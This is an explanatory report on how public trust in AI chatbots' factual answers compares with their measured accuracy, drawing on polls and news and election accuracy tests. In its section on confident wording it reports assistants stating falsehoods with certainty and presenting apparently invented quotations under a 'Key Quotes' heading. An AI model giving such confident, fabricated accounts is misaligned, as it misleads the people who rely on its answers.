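# How fast public trust in AI-generated claims changes relative to their accuracy, and how to forecast it

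## What it means for trust in AI claims to be calibrated

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that search engines print above their links, answer factual questions. Some of their answers, usually called hallucinations, are false but read just as well as the true ones. By March 2026, 51% of American adults had used an AI tool to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 people. Anyone who uses AI this way needs some idea, however vague, of how often the answers are right, and that estimate can be too high or too low.

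*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) traces the term "trust calibration" to John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about trust in automated machinery, and defines it as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. A person may judge a system to be more or less trustworthy than it actually is, and both errors are harmful. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) connects excessive trust with misuse of a technology and insufficient trust with disuse.

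For plain statements of fact, trustworthiness can shrink to a single number. Take a machine-generated claim to be a statement of fact that an AI system produced and that a person reads knowing where it came from. Perceived accuracy, *p*, is the share of the system's claims that the person believes to be correct. Actual accuracy, *a*, is the share that are correct. The calibration gap is the difference between them:

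*g* = *p* − *a*

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for tracking trust while a person uses an AI system, uses a gap of the same form, human trust minus machine trustworthiness. It counts any gap smaller than a threshold as well calibrated, and designers can set a lower threshold where the risks are higher.

The definition works only where somebody can establish the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm comes in. Someone could establish which path is shorter, but nobody could look up beforehand which one will spare the hiker an injury. Benk and Sokol object that researchers have extended trust calibration from the first kind of question to the second in medicine, policing and finance. Their objection doesn't apply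 to factual claims, but much of what people want from a chatbot is advice, for which *a* may have no clear value.

*p* and *a* also have to refer to the same claims. Suppose an assistant gets nearly every capital city right and a third of obscure legal citations wrong. Someone who uses it only for geography and expects it to be right 98% of the time is well calibrated about those questions, but would badly overtrust the citations if they expected the same accuracy there.

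### The arithmetic of the gap

Because *g* is a difference, its change is a difference too:

Δ*g* = Δ*p* − Δ*a*

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and a reader expects 60. The gap between expected and actual accuracy is 60 − 80 = −20. The developer then improves the assistant until it gets 90 right, and the reader, who has noticed some improvement, now expects 65. The gap is now 65 − 90 = −25. The reader's expectation moved in the right direction, but the gap widened because accuracy rose by ten points and the expectation rose by only five. If the reader still expected 60, the gap would be −30.

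The same numbers look worse when expressed as error rates. At the start, the reader expected 40 mistakes in 100 claims when there were 20, twice the true rate. Afterwards, the reader expected 35 when there were 10, three and a half times the true rate. As a system approaches perfect accuracy, a reader whose trust stays at 60% can never be more than 40 points too low, but the ratio of expected to actual errors can grow without limit.

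The gap between trust and accuracy can also close because an AI improves, even if trust stays the same. If a reader expects 95 right answers from an assistant that gets 80, the gap is +15, and it disappears if the assistant improves to 95. So the public can become better or worse calibrated without changing its mind, and steady trust in opinion polls means a constant gap only if accuracy is also steady.

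Average trust can match accuracy even when no individual's trust does. If half the public expects an AI to get 100 of 100 answers right, the other half expects 60, and it actually gets 80, the average gap is zero but everyone is off by 20 points.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A reader with a gap of zero can still accept false claims. Suppose the assistant again gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two readers each accept 80 answers, so both have *p* = 80 and a gap of zero. The first accepts exactly the 80 right answers and makes no mistakes. The second accepts 80 at random, which on average means accepting 16 wrong answers and rejecting 16 right ones, for a total of 32 mistakes. Accepting every answer would produce only 20. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally harmful, the second reader, though perfectly calibrated, does worse than someone who overtrusts by 20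 points.

The two readers differ in discrimination, which is how well a person's trust separates correct claims from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct claim than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as a half. The careful reader scores 1, and the random reader scores 0.5, which is chance.

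In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people were close to chance at telling a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The 122 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o), where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

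Steyvers and colleagues had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, far below what a current system would score on ordinary questions. That limits what the experiment can tell anyone about the size of today's gap. The weak discrimination is harder to set aside, since these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers for themselves, and so do most people who ask a chatbot something they don't know. (Their phrase "calibration gap" has another meaning, by the way: it compares people's confidence with the model's own, where *g* compares it with accuracy.)

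A second experiment in the same study varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, so *p* rose while *a* stayed the same. Uncertain wording lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates how many valid answers are lost when a model recognises its own errors imperfectly. The model starts with an error rate of 25% and a confidence signal with an AUC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it has to discard 52% of its valid ones. Out of 100 answers, about 36 right ones and 2 wrong ones remain. A reader with an AUC of 0.6 who filtered the same way would presumably have to discard more.

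### Saying, doing and approving

Stated trust is the confidence in AI answers that people report in surveys. Reliance is what they do with the answers, such as acting on one without checking it. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a person goes along with the AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much of the research for the opposite habit of measuring trust as one overall self-report, even though calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do.

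People are poor judges of how much they rely on AI. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted how they would like to complete a set of tasks and then completed them. Almost nobody expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but 54% used it for the first task and more than 21% for the second. Using AI is not the same as believing it, but a survey that relied on these predictions would have missed most of this use.

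Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Both figures can be true, because the same person may check AI output on some occasions and not on others. Neither figure measures how many false claims go unnoticed. About 11% of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues said they check when a result looks suspicious, which misses errors that look plausible.

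Judging an AI's reliability more accurately does not necessarily lead to better choices. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also had to pick an answer themselves, and they picked the model's 82% of the time. When the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, participants judged its reliability better without choosing more accurately, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know which to choose instead.

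Approval of AI can change while trust in its answers stays about the same. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026). The share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. Trust in AI companies is also different from trust in AI answers. Good Morning America reported in June 2026 that 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all, but that figure came from a CNN poll question about whether companies would do what is best for their users. A person can doubt that they will and still think the answers are mostly correct.

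Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that, in general, what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. In these terms, perceived accuracy is a thought, approval is largely a feeling, and reliance is an action.

### Why most polls give no number for *p*

To compute a gap, we need *p* as a percentage, but pollsters almost always collect words. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, includes a typical question about how confident people are that information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual. In the summer of 2026, 41% were "somewhat confident". Someone who expects 60 right answers in 100 could choose that phrase, and so could someone who expects 90. If the true rate is 80, the first person undertrusts and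 the second overtrusts.

Small changes in wording also change survey answers a lot. In polls taken days apart in the spring of 2026, 21% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they could trust AI information most or almost all of the time, while 47% told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. The samples also differed, but the 26-point gap is not evidence that people changed their minds.

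Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* (May 2026) contains the survey wording closest to *p*. In April 2025, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how much of the time they think they can trust AI "to provide correct information". The question is about correctness, which *a* measures, and it asks for a frequency.

| Pollster and fieldwork | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
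| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | Confidence that AI information is reliable and factual | 9% extremely or very, 41% somewhat, 49% not very or not at all |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | How often AI chat results are based on facts | 16% always or often, 43% sometimes, 41% rarely or never |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Trust in AI to provide accurate information | 10% a great deal, 37% a fair amount, 26% not much, 19% not at all |
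| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | How much of the time they can trust AI information | 3% almost all, 18% most, 49% only some, 27% hardly ever |
| Verasight, April 2025 | How much of the time they can trust AI to be correct | 2.6% always, 6.4% just about always, 28.6% most, 50.8% some, 11.6% none |

Even the Verasight answers give only a rough estimate of *p*. Taken literally, "some of the time" means anything up to 50%, "most of the time" means 50% to 90%, "just about always" means 90% to 100%, and the two end points mean 0% and 100%. Putting everybody at the bottom of their range gives an average perceived accuracy of about 23%, while putting everybody at the top gives about 60%. Any gap calculated from the question therefore has a 37-point range of uncertainty, even before sampling error. Repeating the question is still useful because a shift in the answers shows which way *p* is moving.

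The word "trust" in these questions is also ambiguous. A person who believes that 85% of answers are right, but can't tell which ones, may reasonably reply that AI deserves trust only some of the time. Trust can also depend on the stakes. One participant quoted by Ryser and colleagues put trust in the same system at 100% when an error would do no harm and at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Kelley and colleagues found that people very familiar with generative AI had 2.34 times the odds of placing high trust in its output, and 2.64 times the odds of believing that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who did not know it. If trust were the same as perceived accuracy, those two odds ratios could not both be above one.

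A better question would be "Out of 100 factual answers from this system, how many do you think are correct?" People would round and guess, but some of the public already thinks in these terms. When Kelley and colleagues asked what more people wanted to know about AI mistakes, respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong and what percentage of errors turn up.

### Three expectations about how trust moves

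People often expect trust to rise with familiarity, as users try a chatbot, find it mostly right, and stop checking. A respondent to Kelley and colleagues described this pattern. Healthcare Dive reported that among people who get health information from AI, 45% of frequent users rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who use it sometimes or rarely. These figures can't show whether trust or use came first, because people who already trust a chatbot will use it more. If familiarity does raise trust, polls should show drift, a slow and sustained climb in the average. For people who trust AI too little, the gap between trust and accuracy would then narrow only if trust rose faster than accuracy.

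Another expectation is that trust falls after failures, as when a lawyer files invented citations, the story spreads, and readers trust every AI answer less. Because *a* is an average over an enormous number of claims, a single notorious error barely changes it, so nearly all of the change in *g* would come from *p*. The evidence from individuals is mixed. Of the LLM users whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, 31% described a significant loss of trust from hallucinations and 49% described no change. In polls, such an effect should appear as a shock, a sudden drop, and the forecaster would then need to estimate how quickly it fades.

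Trust may also split by group, with the young and the old, or the two American parties, moving apart. The average could then stay flat even though most people's views had changed. Americans have not split by party on this question so far. In March 2026, 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats told Quinnipiac University that they could trust AI information at least most of the time. But the parties already differed widely in their concern about AI, with 28% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats very concerned.

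## How accurate AI claims are and how fast that changes

Calculating the calibration gap requires a figure for actual accuracy, *a*, as well as one for trust. Here, *a* should measure how often ordinary people get a correct answer when they ask everyday questions of the product version they actually use, rather than how well models do on the exam questions developers test them with. The most detailed tests of this kind cover news and elections, where journalists and election officials can establish the right answer.

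### Error rates for news and voting

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had produced each one. The broadcasters asked 30 questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025, drawn from real audience searches such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Another 20% figure covers answers with significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, and the rate for each assistant was between 18% and 22%.

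The broadcasters have a stake in this result because they compete with the assistants for readers, but they had a second team check every significant problem that a journalist reported.

The accuracy rate also depends on how serious an error must be to count. Leaving quotations aside, the journalists found no inaccuracy in 50% of the answers, minor inaccuracies in 31% and significant ones in 17%. The assistants' accuracy was therefore about 50% if every inaccuracy counts, and about 81% if only significant ones do.

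These are rates for whole answers, whereas *a* is measured over single claims. Suppose every answer contains ten claims and 20% of answers contain an error. If each faulty answer has one wrong claim, 2% of all claims are wrong, but if every claim in the faulty answers is wrong, 20% are. The rate for answers is therefore an upper limit on the rate for claims, and probably a loose one. Anyone comparing it with a poll should check whether the poll question was about whole answers or single claims.

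In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots on voting information in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. They asked each chatbot 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false claims for each of ten American states, in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, and 12% were wrong or out of date. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the election date as November 4, a day late. Accuracy across the whole country is probably higher, because the researchers picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

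Longer tasks have more chances for error. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots list every race and candidate for an address in each county of the United States. The chatbots left out the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. If each fact has a 98% chance of being right, a guide with 30 independent facts has only about a 55% chance of being free of errors.

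Far less evidence exists about the summaries that search engines show above their links, although more people see them. De la Fuente and colleagues cite figures of about 60% of Americans reading such summaries and about 10% getting news from chatbots. The EBU considered testing Google's summaries but left them out because Google often showed none for current news. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested Google's AI and ChatGPT on voter questions, starting with 497 answers in September and October 2025. Around February 2, 2026, while the study was still running, Google replaced many of the written summaries with plain lists of links, especially for questions about elections. This may have prevented some errors, but the study can't show whether the summaries themselves had become more accurate.

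### How fast the error rate moves

The BBC has come closest to repeating the same test. It tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025. The EBU compared the BBC's 362 answers from the first round with its 237 from the second and found that the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, while the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The rounds were about six months apart, so the first share fell at a rate of about 12 percentage points a year and the second at about 28.

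The BBC observed a 6-point fall in the error rate, but with samples of this size, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise. That is equivalent to anything from a 27-point fall to a 3-point rise per year. But the fall in problems of all kinds is too large to be due to chance alone.

The BBC also changed its method between rounds. It used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have hidden some improvement. But the second round may also have overstated the improvement, because the BBC had to choose most of the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking news, which assistants handle badly.

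Most of the improvement came from Gemini, whose rate of significant inaccuracies dropped from 46% to 25%. That drop alone would lower the four assistants' average by about five points. ChatGPT did not improve, which is unsurprising because it ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds. Accuracy seems to change in steps, when a company replaces the model behind its product, and a yearly rate makes the change look gradual.

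NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found the opposite trend. It tracks how often ten leading chatbots repeat false claims when asked about the news. That share rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard's explanation, quoted by the EBU, is that the chatbots stopped declining to answer once they could search the web, and their non-response rate fell from 31% to zero.

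The doubling of the false-response rate is misleading because refusals fell to zero over the same period. In 2024, 18% of responses were false and 31% were refusals, which leaves 51%. In 2025, 35% were false and none were refusals, which leaves 65%. If the remaining responses were all correct, the chatbots gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. On the same assumption, *a*, which counts only the claims a system makes, fell from 74% (51 out of 69) to 65%, about nine points in a year. Falling refusals can't cause a further decline, because the refusal rate is already zero.

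Neither repeated test gives a dependable yearly rate of change in accuracy. The BBC comparison suggests that serious errors fell by around a fifth in six months, though this figure is uncertain, and the NewsGuard figures show that a product change can reverse such a gain. A forecaster should not assume that accuracy rises smoothly.

Tests from different years are hard to combine into a longer trend because they count errors differently. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), the AI Democracy Projects had more than 40 election officials and AI experts rate five models' answers to 26 voter questions. About half the answers were rated inaccurate by most of the testers, according to Proof News' article of the same title, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. In May 2026, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36%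 of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Date | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | 2024 | 26 voter questions, five models | Most expert testers rated the answer inaccurate | About 50% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | May 2026 | Election questions, four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
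| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Ordinary voter questions in English, six chatbots | Wrong or out of date | 12% |
| Schaul and Duncan | October 2026 | Voter guides for every county, six chatbots | Congressional district missing | 48% |

The last three tests took place within about five months of each other, and their failure rates ranged from 12% to 48%. Chatbots did not change enough to explain a 24-point drop between May and June followed by a large rise by October. The tests used different questions, products and definitions of failure, and these differences affect the results much more than a year's change in the technology does. The drop from 50% in 2024 to 12% in 2026 probably reflects some real progress, but nobody can say how much.

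### Why there is no single accuracy rate

The share of answers with significant problems varies widely by subject, even within one test. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, complicated timelines and questions that mix fact with opinion.

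Accuracy also varies by product and language. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 89% of the English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, against 61% of Muse Spark's. The researchers ran each question only once and collected Muse Spark's answers by hand, so small differences between products mean little, but this one is large. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish. Overall, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and the share that were wrong or out of date rose from 12% to 18%. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker who trust the same chatbot equally can therefore have different calibration gaps.

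Web access helps with recent events, since a model without it is limited to its training data. But a chatbot that searches can still repeat outdated or incorrect information it finds. In the EBU's test, Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 20% of DeepSeek's English answers relied on past election cycles even with web search switched on. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors in their voter guides to websites whose incorrect information also appeared to come from AI.

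Finally, the rate depends on the mix of questions. If users ask a share *w* of easy questions, which the system gets right at rate *e*, and the rest are hard ones, which it gets right at rate *h*, then

*a* = *w* × *e* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and 90% of what people ask is easy. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A better version gets 98% and 75% right. Users notice that it can handle more, and half of their questions are now hard. Overall accuracy in use falls to 86.5%, although the new version is better on both kinds of question. A tester who kept the original mix would have measured a rise to 95.7%.

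People plausibly bring harder questions as systems get better, because someone who has seen a chatbot draft a letter is more likely to try it on a tax problem. None of the tests above tracked what users ask over time, so the size of the effect is unknown. A shift to harder questions would mean that a repeated test with fixed questions can overstate how much accuracy has improved for users. It would also mean that steady trust in the polls might be a fair response to steady accuracy in use, even while the models improve quickly.

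### Confident wording

Wrong answers often sound certain, which makes a 20% error rate hard for readers to cope with. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that this had not happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

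Part of the explanation is how developers score models. OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training for a high score favours guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The researchers suggest changing evaluations to stop penalising uncertainty.

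An answer's layout can also mislead. In the EBU's test, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. For example, Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included two quotations that appeared to be invented and one that was altered. The altered quotation and one of the apparently invented ones were under the heading "Key Quotes". A long list of sources doesn't guarantee accuracy either. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between how a chatbot cites sources and how accurate it is. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did similarly well with very different numbers and kinds of sources.

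The cues that readers without expert knowledge can see are tone, length and citations, and none of these reliably separates true claims from false ones. This helps to explain why Steyvers and colleagues found that people were only weakly able to tell the two apart.

### What people come to believe

Errors in AI answers don't necessarily leave people with false beliefs. People may ignore a wrong claim or already know better, and they may gain more from the correct claims than they lose from the wrong ones. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous month, and 87% of those who had done so considered the information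 accurate.

They then ran an experiment with 1,147 British residents. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, half of them true and half false. Each participant researched two of the four topics, and the other two served as a comparison. Each was randomly assigned to do the research with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again.

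Beliefs moved towards the truth in both groups. Among chatbot users, agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones. Among search engine users, it rose by 0.08 and fell by 0.10. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Beliefs in true and false statements changed no differently than with the ordinary version.

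Luettgau and colleagues' evidence that chatbots and search improved people's knowledge is much firmer than their evidence that the two are equally good. In their statistical model, they estimated the effect of research on the distance between belief in true and in false statements at 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance that any difference within 0.05 of zero was negligible, and they counted the result as support for equality because the interval contained this whole range. Under the usual rule, the interval has to fit inside the range. Here it extends beyond both ends, so the data are compatible with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about half more effective.

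Chatbots should be compared with search, because most people who give up chatbots will go back to it. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, noted in the article that traditional search was never perfectly neutral or useful. A person who overtrusts a chatbot may have overtrusted search results just as much.

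Luettgau and colleagues chose topics with long public records, which are easier for chatbots than breaking news. Their chatbots also could not search the web, unlike most of today's. People in the search group mostly saw ordinary search results. Search engines now put AI summaries at the top of the page, so repeating the experiment would partly compare one AI system with another.

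## What repeated surveys show about the speed of change

Measuring how fast trust changes requires asking the public the same question more than once, and few pollsters have done this for the accuracy of AI answers. The best American series comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. It asked adults how confident they were that information from AI is reliable and factual. The share who were not very or not at all confident was 61% in October 2023, 64% in August 2024 and 49% in August 2026.

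| Answer | October 2023 | August 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very confident | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat confident | 33% | 30% | 41% |
| Not very confident | 35% | 38% | 30% |
| Not at all confident | 26% | 26% | 19% |
| People interviewed | 1,017 | 1,019 | 1,036 |

The question's wording changed after the first poll. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) reports that the 2023 question was about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Bing Chat", while the later one covered AI, chatbots and search results together. Only the last two polls used identical wording, so comparing them gives the cleanest measure of how fast trust changed. Even so, people in 2026 were judging newer products than people in 2024.

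### The sampling error of a change

Each poll reaches about a thousand people, so part of any difference between two polls comes from who happened to take part. AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 4.0 percentage points for the 2024 poll and 4.1 for the 2026 poll, at 95% confidence. A simple random sample of 1,036 people would have a margin of about 3.0. AP-NORC's margins are larger because it counts some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, which makes averages noisier. The 2026 poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 570 people.

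Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for a change is smaller than the sum of the two margins. It is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4.0² + 4.1²) = 5.7

The 15-point fall therefore has a margin of error of about 6 points, which puts the true fall between 9 and 21 points. Over two years, the fall averaged 7.5 points a year, give or take 3. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce a fall this large, but it could easily produce the 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024.

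The rate depends on the starting point. Measured from October 2023, the fall is 12 points in 2.8 years, or a little over 4 points a year, give or take 2. If the August 2024 sample happened to include too many sceptics, the higher rate overstates how fast the fall was.

Two polls also can't show what happened between them, but NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) provides some evidence. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults from the panel that AP-NORC uses how much they trusted information provided by AI. Of these, 5% trusted it a lot, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% not at all. Nine months later, AP-NORC's question produced almost the same distribution. If the two questions measure the same thing, most of the fall happened by November 2025, at about 11 points a year, and trust then barely changed. But people may be quicker to say they have "some trust" in information than that they are "somewhat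 confident" it is factual, and NORC has asked its question only once.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. The cumulative response rate for the 2024 poll was 4.5%, after accounting for people who declined to join the panel, left it or skipped that survey. People who join survey panels may be more comfortable with technology than those who refuse. This bias would distort every reading, but it would cancel out of the difference between two readings if it stayed the same size.

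AP-NORC also asked about other sources, which helps check whether the 2026 sample was simply more trusting in general. The share with little or no trust in what AI chatbots say about the government fell from 81% to 71%. Over the same two years, that share fell from 50% to 48% for national newspapers, from 66% to 64% for social media, and by 5 or 6 points for online-only news sites and video platforms such as YouTube. It rose from 51% to 54% for federal agencies. Some of the change may therefore reflect less distrust of online sources in general, but distrust fell most for AI chatbots.

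Answers to two more AI questions moved the same way. The share who thought results from AI chat programs are rarely or never based on facts fell from 51% to 41%, and for AI-assisted search engines it fell from 45% to 36%. These shifts are weaker confirmation than they look, because the same people answered all the questions. If the 2026 sample happened to include too many AI enthusiasts, the answers to every AI question would have shifted in the same direction.

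Another pair of figures in these polls, 7% in 2024 and 15% in 2026, can't be compared. AP-NORC (2026) reported them in a press release as a rise in the use of AI-powered search results, but they match the shares of people who had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in an AI tool to report an election's outcome accurately. The 2024 question was about AI chatbots and a presidential election, whereas the 2026 question was about AI-powered search results and the midterms.

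### Doubt softened more than confidence grew

In AP-NORC's main series, the share of Americans who doubted AI information fell by 15 points. The share who were "somewhat confident" in it rose by 11 points, and the share who were "extremely" or "very" confident rose by only 4. The margin on that 4-point rise is about 3 points, so strong confidence grew by roughly 2 points a year, give or take 1.5.

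The apparent speed therefore depends on which answers a pollster counts as trust. Quinnipiac University's nearly flat figure counts only people who trust AI information most or almost all of the time, so it doesn't change when someone moves from trusting AI "hardly ever" to "only some of the time". This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Quinnipiac described the answers as a whole as largely unchanged. Some of AP-NORC's fall may have come before April 2025 or after March 2026, when Quinnipiac was not asking.

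AP-NORC's question about how often chat results are based on facts allows a rough estimate of how fast perceived accuracy, *p*, has changed, though none of these answers measures *p* directly. If "always" counts as 100, "often" as 75, "sometimes" as 50, "rarely" as 25 and "never" as 0, the average rose from 34 in 2024 to 40 in 2026. That is a rise of about 6 points, with a margin of error of 3, or about 3 points a year. The scores are arbitrary, so the levels mean little, but the rise is nearly the same if "often" counts as 80 and "rarely" as 20.

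With *p* rising at that rate, the calibration gap rose only if accuracy improved by less than about 3 points a year. The BBC's repeated test of news answers suggested that accuracy improved faster than that, and so faster than trust, but the test's margin of error was wide.

### Series that barely moved

*Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) describes a longer series with a different result. The market research company Conjointly surveyed about 500 Americans in each of 14 waves between June 2023 and December 2025, asking how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that software using AI is trustworthy. The share who agreed stayed between 26% and 35% and showed no upward trend after the end of 2023. Over the full 30 months, the share who used ChatGPT frequently rose from 11% to 23%.

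Most of the 9-point range is probably noise. If the true share had been 30% throughout, 14 samples of 500 people would typically have spread over about 7 points, and somewhat more after weighting. Many small waves can still reveal a trend better than two larger polls. A straight line fitted to the waves since the end of 2023 would have a margin of error of about 2 points a year, compared with 3 for AP-NORC's two polls, so a rise of 7 points a year in this measure would have been obvious.

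The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the two questions are about different things. "Software that uses AI" includes a bank's fraud detector and a phone's camera, and "trustworthy" can refer to privacy or to the company's motives. Conjointly's scale also has a midpoint, which many people who would call themselves "somewhat confident" might choose. Its 26% to 35% may therefore be closer to AP-NORC's top categories than to AP-NORC's doubtful ones. If so, the surveys mostly agree. Strong trust grew by about 2 points a year in AP-NORC's polls and hardly moved in the other two series, but the margins of error overlap, and a rise of about 1 point a year would fit all three.

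Differences between the samples matter too. Conjointly weights its answers by age and gender, while AP-NORC includes education in its weighting. In NORC's November 2025 survey, 61% of people with a bachelor's degree had at least some trust in AI information, compared with 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school. With that 20-point gap, a sample with 10 points too many graduates would overstate trust by about 2 points.

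Quinnipiac University interviews people by phone, while nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents answer online. In principle, people may answer an interviewer differently than they would online. The effect of the answer options is easier to show. In March 2026, 65% of the people Quinnipiac called opposed an AI data center in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 49% opposition to new data centers in people's areas, from a survey that ended the same month. That survey also offered "neither" as an answer, and 30% chose it.

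Wording, sample and mode mostly affect the level of trust a survey series reports, so the measured rate of change can be sound even when the level is badly off, provided the pollster keeps all three fixed. Changing them between rounds distorts the rate, and the margin of error doesn't account for that distortion.

Differences between surveys can reflect who was asked rather than a change in trust. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 56% of people who use AI were not confident that chatbots give accurate health information. In a more recent poll, KFF found that about eight in ten of the adults who had not used AI for health advice trusted it "not too much" or "not at all". These figures don't show that trust fell, because people who have not used AI for health advice can be expected to trust it less.

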